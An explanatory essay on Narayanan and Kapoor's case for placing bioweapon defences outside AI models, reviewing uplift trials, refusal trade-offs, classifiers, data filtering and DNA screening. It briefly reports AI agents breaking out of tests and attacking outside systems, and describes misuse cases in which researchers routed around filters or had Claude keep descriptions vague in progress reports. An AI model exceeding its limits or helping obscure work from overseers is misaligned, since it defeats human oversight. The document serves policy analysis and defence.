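# Narayanan and Kapoor on AI and bioweapons: the case for defences outside the model and against rules built on forecasts

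## What do Narayanan and Kapoor claim about AI and bioweapons, and which policies do they oppose?

A biological weapon is a virus, bacterium or toxin released on purpose to cause disease. Since large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) came into wide use, researchers and governments have argued over whether they could help someone with little training make one. The two main remedies under discussion are training models to refuse dangerous questions, which AI companies already do, and limiting which models a company may release, which some legislators want. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think both remedies target the wrong stage. They argue that a would-be bioterrorist's real difficulties begin after the chatbot has answered, with getting materials and equipment and doing the laboratory work, and that governments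 should put their main defences there.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard bioterrorism as a real danger. In their best-known essay, they apply the term "speculative" to catastrophic misalignment, not to bioterrorism. Catastrophic misalignment means that an AI system itself acts against the intent of the people who built or use it and does enormous damage. By calling this risk "speculative", they mean that its true size may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. On bioterrorism, they object to the argument that the state should restrict AI models now because AI might make a biological attack easier.

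Narayanan is a professor of computer science, and Kapoor is finishing a doctorate at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They became known for AI Snake Oil, a newsletter and 2024 book that debunked inflated claims about AI products. The digital-rights group EFF said tens of thousands of researchers, policy makers, journalists and enthusiasts followed the newsletter. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said they were shifting their focus from AI's present effects to its medium-term future, and announced a book for 2027.

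Narayanan and Kapoor's word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies, though over decades and through the choices of people and institutions. As the guide restates it, their core thesis is that a long causal chain runs from a new AI capability to any effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They apply the same reasoning to bioweapons.

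### What an attack takes, and what AI might add

A biological attack has several stages. The attacker must know what to make and how, and published science covers much of this. They also need materials, which may include DNA that a commercial supplier makes to order. They must then work in a laboratory with living cultures, which die easily and can infect the person handling them, and finally release the agent. The laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and rarely manage to write down.

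Since the attacker must pass through all of these stages, a defender can choose which ones to guard. A downstream defence is a protection outside the AI model, at a point the attacker must pass to do harm. The standard example is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and whether the sequence is dangerous. A model-level safeguard is a protection built into or around the model, such as a trained refusal or a filter on its answers.

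Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. It depends on the baseline, which is what the person could do without the system. A chatbot that reproduces a textbook gives a great deal of uplift to someone with no other source of information, but almost none to someone in a library. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow.

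Much of the policy dispute concerns open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can alter the model and run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot then recall the model, see what people ask it, or stop them from retraining it not to refuse requests.

### The argument in numbered form

Three texts carry the argument. *AI safety is not a model property*, a newsletter post of March 2024, attacks the idea that anyone can certify a model as safe without knowing how people will use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, sets out the whole worldview. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson,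 who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary state action. Biology is the main subject of none of them. It appears as an example, beside phishing, disinformation and hacking, and gets little more than a paragraph at a time. (Kapoor is also one of the thirteen authors of a paper devoted to the subject, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*.) Put in order, the passages in the three essays make this argument:

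1. AI adds little to the information about biological weapons that anyone can already find.
2. The hard steps in a biological attack are physical: obtaining materials and equipment, doing the laboratory work, releasing the product.
3. A model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the difference usually lies in the user's purpose and circumstances, which the model does not have before it.
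4. The main defences against misuse therefore belong downstream of the model.
5. Restrictions on AI models that rest on contested forecasts of harm are neither justified nor durable.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should guard the physical steps of a biological attack and build society's capacity to cope with one. They say governments should not try to prevent bioterrorism by limiting who may build, publish or use AI models.

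The first premise is the one people quote, but the argument depends much more on the second. Even if a chatbot explained pathogens far better than any website, an attacker would still have to buy materials and equipment and grow the pathogen. The second premise combines two kinds of obstacle. A government can control the sale of materials and equipment. Laboratory skill, however, is a kind of knowledge, and if AI turned out to teach it well, that part of the obstacle would shrink even if sales were controlled.

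Premise 4 follows from premises 2 and 3 only with a further claim, made in the 2025 essay, that whatever defences society adopts against existing bioterrorism "will also be effective against AI-enabled bioterrorism". This is plausible as long as, even with AI, roughly the same number of attackers face the same obstacles. It would be less plausible if AI produced many more competent attackers or helped them get past those obstacles.

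Premise 5 contains two independent claims. The first, about justification, is moral and political: a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The second, about durability, is practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and by the 2026 essay's estimate the public can get frontier capabilities within a few months at most. A restriction could therefore fail to contain those capabilities even if the forecast behind it were sound.

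### How the wording moved between 2024 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor were looking for bottlenecks before they made their argument about bioweapons. In March 2023, their newsletter published a post on whether Meta's LLaMA model would set off a wave of disinformation. According to its subtitle, the cost of producing disinformation was already very low, so it wasn't the bottleneck.

A year later Narayanan and Kapoor treated pathogens the same way. People were alarmed that language models could tell bioterrorists how to create them, "but that information is readily available on the internet." This is about as bluntly as they ever put it, but they never claimed that uplift was zero. In the same paragraph they accept that AI could help with the harder steps, since a general-purpose tool has some use in almost all knowledge work.

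By April 2025 their emphasis had changed. "The risk of bioweapons is real," they wrote in the Knight Institute essay, and they expected bioterrorists to find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. They denied only that this makes bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk". They objected to the AI label because governments already underinvest in preventing pandemics, and they thought that recasting an old danger as an AI danger would pull effort towards AI-specific measures and away from the neglected ones. Elsewhere in the essay they list a sudden jump in offensive capability, "such as enabling bioterrorists", among the shocks that a society should prepare for, so by then their framework had to allow for the possibility of large uplift.

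In May 2026 they conceded a little more, writing that AI "may lower some information barriers". Their passage on biology relies on the obstacles that remain, and no longer on the comparison with the internet. Those obstacles now include specialised equipment and tacit know-how as well as materials.

The 2026 essay also responds to Thompson, who had accepted their view that AI will change the labour market slowly but feared that it could become dangerous fast. They replied that their arguments about jobs and misuse had always been separate. Jobs change slowly because firms have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a terrorist has to do none of that. Their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much resilience a society builds.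 Resilience is the capacity to limit, withstand and recover from harm, built up before the harm occurs.

Given this clarification, evidence that offices are slow to adopt AI is no longer reassuring about bioterrorism, and the balance between attack and defence can shift. Narayanan and Kapoor's worked examples of a balance that favours defenders come from computer security, where defenders can run bug-finding tools on their own systems and repair what they find. They write that the same analysis applies to biology, and they list steps to guard. They suggest that AI could help assess the danger of new compounds, but they do not argue that it will help defenders more than attackers.

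Their general position on policy stayed the same for the rest of the year, though the events they were responding to changed. In July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He added, "We're not AI skeptics." In September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discussed a series of cases in which AI agents had broken out of their tests and attacked outside systems, and offered a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL. It applies their May position to AI risks in general: its founding theses favour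 a "broad portfolio of defenses" with resilience at the centre, and its founders expect highly capable models to stay widely available.

### Policies they oppose and policies they accept

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term nonproliferation for most of what they oppose, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. The table gives their positions on the measures relevant to biology. A compute threshold, in the third row, is an amount of training computation above which special rules apply to a model. Red teaming means having people play the attacker to find out what a system makes possible.

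| Measure | Position | Their reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to build or release powerful models | Oppose | Malicious actors ignore them, and enforcement must grow harsher as training gets cheaper | 2025 essay, 2026 essay |
| Bans on open-weight models | Oppose | They concentrate the market and leave society dependent on a few models | 2025 essay, 2026 essay |
| Compute thresholds | Oppose | The usual figure, 10^26 operations, has no meaningful basis | 2024 post |
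| Removing dual-use abilities from models | Oppose, with limited exceptions | It centralises control and weakens resilience | 2025 essay |
| Transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | Accept | They help however AI develops | 2025 essay |
| Duties on anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse | Accept | An account's whole history reveals more than a single question | 2024 post |
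| Red teaming for early warning | Accept | Defenders learn what attackers will soon be able to do | 2024 post, 2026 essay |
| Voluntary testing before release | Accept | It can give defenders time to prepare | 2026 essay |
| Screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials | Accept | They work whether or not the attacker used AI | 2026 essay |

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not against training models to refuse harmful requests. They grant that refusals make misuse somewhat harder for casual wrongdoers, but they would not rely on refusals to stop a determined one.

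Narayanan and Kapoor have softened their position on export controls for AI chips. In their 2025 essay, they gave such controls as an example of nonproliferation, which they told policymakers to reject. A year later, they called the American controls "a modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree, though they doubted that the controls do much to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

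The monitoring duty covers companies that host models for others, including open-weight models. This leaves a gap that matters for biology, because an attacker can download an open-weight model and run it at home, where no hosting company would report them.

The 2026 essay distinguishes drastic measures from mild ones by three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts on anticipated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Licensing AI models to prevent bioterrorism has at least the first two. A law that made DNA screening compulsory arguably has them too, since it would act before an attack and put the cost on suppliers and honest customers. The three marks alone therefore do not explain why Narayanan and Kapoor favour such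 a law and oppose licensing.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear nonproliferation was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around, whereas AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They are willing to use a bottleneck where they think one exists, so they want governments to control the physical requirements of a biological attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open models is also conditional. In their 2025 essay, they recommend promoting competition through open releases "cautiously", because that policy could backfire if AI became much harder to control than they expect, and they ask governments to become better prepared to change course.

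## Does AI give a would-be attacker more than the internet already does?

Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that AI adds little to the information anyone can already find. This depends on comparing AI with those existing sources, which hardly anyone working on biological risk had done before 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains how to make this comparison. Narayanan is also one of its 25 authors. The paper concerns open-weight models, but the method works for closed ones too.

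### The marginal-risk framework

An analyst who follows the method takes six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk: how an attacker could do the same harm without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as controls on buying raw materials, and how well they work.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, measured against steps 2 and 3.
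5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and his co-authors then graded seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Their biosecurity example was a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, who warned that people without training could obtain and create pandemic pathogens. The paper got full marks for identifying the threat, partial marks for existing defences and none for the other four steps. Gopal and colleagues had not compared the model with the internet or looked at how a terrorist would manage without AI.

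Kapoor and colleagues concluded only that the research could not settle how much AI adds to biosecurity risk. This leaves the marginal risk unknown and does not show that it is low. They did judge the marginal risk low when AI is used to find flaws in software, and considerable when it is used to make fake sexual images of real people.

The framework also leaves the analyst to choose the baseline, and that choice can greatly affect the result. If each developer compares its new model only with the last one, every release can look harmless while the total help AI gives an attacker keeps growing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison, made before the company released its model Beam, which tested whether novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with Beam than with Kimi K3, a rival model. The trial was small, involved no laboratory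 work and gave no statistically significant result. Even a large trial of this design would not show how much more both models help novices than a search engine does. Most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with any baseline, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### Why the weakest stage matters most

Besides a baseline, Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain of steps from a malicious idea to the release of a pathogen, and to identify the step at which a particular AI system helps. They found no empirical study that connected better access to information with success at any later step. They concluded that the evidence available by 2025 did not support popular fears about AI and biological risk.

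A calculation with invented numbers shows why the later stages matter. Suppose an attack has four stages. Each percentage is the attacker's chance of completing that stage after completing the earlier ones, so multiplying the four gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

| | Information | Materials | Laboratory work | Release | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.10% |
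| AI improves information only | 90% | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.18% |
| AI also improves laboratory work | 90% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 1.80% |

In the second row, AI is very good at teaching the attacker facts, but the attacker still fails more than 99.8% of the time. Even perfect information would raise the overall chance of success only to 0.20%, because the other three stages limit it. In the third row, AI also raises the chance of succeeding in the laboratory from 2% to 20%, so the overall chance rises tenfold.

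The modest gain in the second row depends on the assumption that the attacker started with a 50% chance of finding the information, which AI could at most double. If the internet alone had given them a 5% chance, the same AI would have multiplied the total by 18, from 0.01% to a still low 0.18%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need both factual premises, the first to keep the proportional gain small and the second to keep the total low.

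### The first experiments measured planning

The earliest study had no comparison group. In 2023 Soice and colleagues gave chatbots to three groups of three or four students without scientific training, watched them plan a biological attack, and concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. Peppin and colleagues pointed out that the study couldn't show how well the students would have done with a search engine instead.

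Two studies in early 2024 compared people using the internet alone with people who also had a language model. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, assigned 45 people with varied expertise to plan an attack, and the plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates, using GPT-4, a model from 2023, and also found no statistically significant improvement among those with the model. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on both studies, so they are less independent than they look.

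Narayanan and Kapoor criticised OpenAI's study within weeks, even though these results fit their first premise. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they praised OpenAI for using the internet as a baseline but objected that it had tested only a few hours of searching for information, not obtaining a laboratory, reagents and equipment. "The real question is whether AI can help adversaries acquire these resources," they wrote. If a planning exercise is too limited to show that AI is dangerous, it is also too limited to show that AI is safe.

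### Written tests turn against the first premise

By 2025 the results of planning exercises had changed. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial of its model Claude Opus 4 in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The groups were small and did no laboratory work, but this was the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for, and on planning the result went against their first premise.

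The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in the same year, is narrower, with 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. Some include a photograph. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The 36 expert virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44%, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks such results.

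Much of the test covers practical know-how that experts seldom write down, so these scores weaken the claim that the internet already holds whatever a chatbot can offer. They also make premises 1 and 2 harder to separate, because a model could put into words some of what people call tacit knowledge.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested what novices can do with AI on written and computer-based work, which a model's own score does not show. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience took on longer computer tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI in the study were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the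 internet. According to Scale Labs, which took part in the study, the novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests.

### What happened in a real laboratory

For the physical stages, the best evidence is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting five tasks. The tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants any technique, and the staff who judged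 the results did not know which group each person was in.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of those with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three.

This is strong support for the second premise. About 19 people in 20 failed, with or without AI, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory, unlimited attempts and eight weeks. The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and they calculate that, with so few people finishing, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing the central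 sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 (AI was a hindrance) to 2.35. This estimate comes from a statistical model that pooled all the tasks and that they chose after the fact.

In the invented example, multiplying the 2% chance of laboratory success by 1.32, on top of the better information, raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds to 0.24%. Using the top of the range instead raises it to 0.42%. Both are real increases from 0.10% but far below the 1.80% in the table's last row.

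The trial casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim that growing cells in a laboratory without killing them is one of the hard parts of bioterrorism. Of the novices with only the internet, 55% managed it, compared with 69% of those with AI. The trial's researchers had also expected it to be difficult. Most people got stuck later, at assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

The trial also did not test whether AI helps someone acquire a laboratory, equipment and materials, because the organisers supplied them. Narayanan and Kapoor had called this step the real question.

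### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The computer-task study and the laboratory trial used models of the same generation, so progress in AI does not explain why one found a fourfold gain and the other found almost none. Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions and include the relevant facts, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. In the trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, and the heaviest users of AI did no better at growing cells than the lightest. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

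A test gives credit for each correct answer, but someone making a virus has to get every step right. They can improve at nearly all the steps and still not finish.

A third explanation is that the models often gave incorrect advice. SecureBio and RAND found this when they reviewed the participants' conversations with the chatbots (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Hong and colleagues had noticed the same in the DNA task, where people with AI ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on these points.

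This changes what the trial can prove about the second premise. A better chatbot would help the novices little if they failed because manual skills take time to learn, but if they failed partly because the chatbot gave them wrong advice, that part of the barrier shrinks with each new model. Only a new trial can show how much more of the work novices would finish with correct advice. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

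Some of SecureBio's scientists, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), go further. They argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. Many novices in the trial succeeded at growing cells, which is evidence for this. But nearly everyone in the same trial failed the central tasks, and a real attacker would have to build the laboratory first.

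### The models of 2026

Scores on the virology test have kept rising since the trial. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, more than any of the human experts who had taken the test. SecureBio later tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that September, with OpenAI's protective filters off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had seen. That figure excludes the questions the model refused to answer.

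Astra did not improve on every test. It scored 65.9% on SecureBio's test about especially dangerous human pathogens, slightly below its predecessor, and its score on a test of rare expert knowledge fell from 67.6% to 61.6%. OpenAI's own tests also gave mixed results. When Astra had to explain in its own words how to repair a faulty published procedure, it scored 41%, or 45% if refusals count as correct, while a strong human expert scores 54%. As a precaution, OpenAI still treats the model as able to give novices meaningful help towards known biological threats, but says laboratory studies may change this conclusion.

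Developers still rely heavily on such tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers can easily repeat these tests with every new model, unlike an eight-week laboratory trial. The models in Active Site's trial were more than a year old by the time Astra came out.

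Judging by these scores, Narayanan and Kapoor's unqualified 2024 claim about what the internet already offers is out of date. Their milder 2026 wording, that AI may lower some information barriers, fits the results better, though "some" now looks cautious.

### Viruses that no website describes

All of the trials above concern known procedures. AI can also produce new designs, and it makes little sense to compare these with what is on the internet. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI models trained on genetic sequences to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The general press covered the subject again in August 2026, in Shanklin's *AI is now making new viruses* (2026), on the technology site Engadget, and in Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design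 new viruses. What could go wrong?*, which was about research outpacing regulation.

This work weakens the first premise, and better search engines would not change that. It does not weaken the second, because skilled scientists had to make and test every design, and most designs failed. The viruses also posed no threat to people. General-purpose chatbots do not appear to have reached the same level. OpenAI gave Astra four tests related to designing new biological agents, and it scored below the company's danger threshold on all four. On one, predicting which altered virus shells would assemble, it did no better than its predecessor.

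### Who has been using AI for dangerous biology

Experiments show what people could do with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a rare account of what some have done with it. In September 2026 the company described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development:

- A platform gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve. One request was for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked it.
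- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system.
- A researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for optimising them, with new painkillers as the stated aim.
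- Another researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries. The company, which sells the models, admits that it cannot reliably tell a user's intent in technical work of this kind. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise.

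The people in these cases were working scientists rather than untrained novices like those in the trials, and at least some had access to serious laboratories. In the invented example, a professional virologist's chance of completing the laboratory stage might be 80% instead of 2%, so the obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on most would hardly slow such a person. AI could still save them time on planning, analysis and paperwork, though it is uncertain how much it saved in these cases. Anthropic judged that the help in the bird flu case was mostly clerical, but that case involved its weakest models, and it expects the effect to grow as models improve. Anthropic does not regard the five cases as evidence that an attack made easier by Claude is imminent.

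## Should the defence sit in the model or outside it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on the model based on their third premise, that a model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a document, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that a phishing attack has many steps, such as reading social media profiles and choosing targets, and that only the attacker's own software connects them. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email.

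Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, and so would a student or a drug developer. To rule out helping a bioterrorist, a model would have to refuse all help with bioengineering.

A model that lacks this context will sometimes help an attacker (a false negative) and sometimes turn away an honest user (a false positive). A stricter filter stops more attackers but also turns away more honest users. Better training cannot remove this trade-off, because the conversation does not contain the information needed to tell attackers from honest users.

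Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to review an account's history than to judge single requests. An account may have made hundreds of requests, which together reveal more than any one of them. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter misuse. Human analysts can take their time, and if an attack has already happened, they can use it as evidence of intent. In biology, though, nobody wants to wait for an attack to provide that evidence. The cases Anthropic described in September 2026 also suggest that a long history may not be enough, since the company could follow weeks of a scientist's work and still not tell what it was for.

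### When refusing makes sense anyway

In their 2024 post in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They want models to refuse to produce content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally put nonconsensual sexual images of real people in the same group. A reader objected that a model cannot detect consent, so it can refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and corrected the post, but added that a blanket refusal to generate nudes, unlike one to write emails, is "a worthwhile tradeoff" for many developers.

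This correction weakens their argument about biology. They concede that a developer can sensibly block a whole category of requests without knowing who is asking, as long as honest users lose little compared with the harm avoided. Suppose a share *p* of the people making a given kind of request mean harm, helping one of them does expected harm *H*, and an answer is worth *B* to an honest user. Refusing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. The figures below are invented.

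| Kind of request | Value to an honest user (*B*) | Share who mean harm (*p*) | Expected harm from helping one of them (*H*) | Expected harm per request (*pH*) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive email | $1 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $0.10 | Answer |
| Growing cells in general | $100 | 1 in 10 million | $10 million | $1 | Answer |
| Detailed work on a pandemic virus | $100 | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10,000 | Refuse |

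The $1 billion in the last row is the cost of a $10 trillion pandemic multiplied by a 1 in 10,000 increase in its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the first two rows, which cover most of what a bioterrorist would ask. In the last row, the model can refuse without knowing the user's purpose. Answering would be the better policy if the help were at least a hundred times less useful to an attacker, which could be true given how little AI helped novices in the laboratory trial. It would also be the better policy if an answer were worth more than $10,000 to the average honest user, and it might be worth that much to a vaccine researcher.

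Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thought they had made several important points and some incorrect ones. In his view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, while other measures belong in the system around the model or in the setting where people use it. He wrote that finding the best place takes skill and careful consideration, and that blanket statements excluding either kind of measure are unhelpful.

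Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they say that aligning models is not useless. But they hold that defences against misuse must primarily sit outside the model, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

O'Keefe's position looks stronger if a barrier can be useful without being perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Neither exists, but no defence outside the model is perfect either. If a filter makes half of all would-be attackers give up, it halves the danger. A partial barrier is worth less, though, if the people it stops can easily get the same help elsewhere, for instance by downloading an open-weight model.

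Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate alignment, which they argue depends on context and preferences, from "capability control", which puts hard limits on what a model may do for anyone. They sort the methods of capability control into controls on training data, changes to the model itself, and filters on its inputs and outputs. The argument from context applies mainly to leaving the model to judge intentions, and has less force against a narrow limit that applies to everybody.

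### Filters, vetted users and missing knowledge

Developers have since built all of these. Most large AI companies now run classifiers, which are separate models that look for dangerous biology in questions and answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the cost of these classifiers at close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. They mostly judge the subject of a conversation, not the user's motives. In the bird flu case that Anthropic reported, the classifiers kept a researcher off its stronger models but not its two weakest.

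Vetted access is a more direct answer to the argument from context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the same problem as Narayanan and Kapoor, that one question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. It proposes that only verified users receive answers that could be used for both good and harm. A virologist would prove their identity and employment once, and the filter would relax for them. In the table above, this lowers *p* and raises *B* for the people who pass verification. The paper is only a high-level proposal, and verification is difficult when people reach a model through intermediaries. Anthropic's cases included a platform that gave virologists covert access and a customer who came through a reseller.

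Narayanan and Kapoor have a reason to be wary of giving models more context. In 2025 they warned that a model with access to a user's personal data, such as search history, would be a security risk because someone could steal the data. Vetting avoids most of this risk, since the company can check a person's credentials without the model reading their files.

Neither measure helps once a developer has published a model's parameters, because users can run the model without the company's filters. For open-weight models, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on biological threats. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. According to the University of Oxford (2025), whose researchers took part, the filtered model resisted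 training on up to 25,000 papers about topics such as virology and bioweapons, making the method over ten times more effective than the best earlier ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering works better as models get larger, which is encouraging because many safeguards work less well.

O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, finds it hard to reconcile the positive results with OpenAI's negative ones, and asks for more public research. Anthropic scored training documents for harmfulness and removed the worst, but says it is still an open question how precisely a developer can target harmful information, because general scientific knowledge is useful to both honest and malicious users. This is the argument from context, applied to documents instead of requests. All these kinds of safeguards can fail, and Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The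 Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that harmful knowledge may persist in biology models even after filtering.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most removal of knowledge from models, because defenders would lose useful abilities while motivated attackers trained their own models. This is a fair objection to removing biology from every model, but it is much less persuasive against removing a small body of dangerous virology from open-weight models while vetted scientists keep access to it elsewhere. Filtering out that material might even serve their larger aim, because a government has less reason to ban an open-weight model that contains little information about pathogens.

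### How DNA synthesis screening works

Narayanan and Kapoor want defences against bioweapons at "the procurement and screening stages", when an attacker is buying what they need. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* gives a good reason for this: if an attack still requires synthetic DNA, special equipment and controlled materials, governments can control access to them whether models are open or closed, and even if the models' safeguards fail.

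When a laboratory orders DNA, a supplier that screens orders first checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the product. Software then compares the ordered sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code that help make a pathogen or toxin dangerous. If the software finds a match, a trained person reviews it, asks the customer about the work if necessary, and decides whether to fill, refuse or report the order. A person needs to review matches because a matching sequence may not be dangerous. Under the 2024 American framework, a supplier could exempt matching sequences that posed no known risk of disease or toxicity, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

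The DNA supplier faces the same problem of context as the AI company. A vaccine developer and a terrorist may order the same sequence, and the supplier can't tell the purpose from the sequence alone. It therefore screens orders against a narrow list of dangerous items and also checks the customer, much as an AI company can combine a biology filter with vetted access. If missing context ruled out one of these approaches, it would rule out the other. The supplier does have some practical advantages, because it ships a physical product to an address and few customers have any reason to order the sequences on the list.

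Screening also makes mistakes. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that it had tested four screening programs on dangerous proteins redesigned by AI. The results varied widely, and one program missed most of the redesigned versions. After repairs, the programs still missed about 3% of the versions judged most likely to work.

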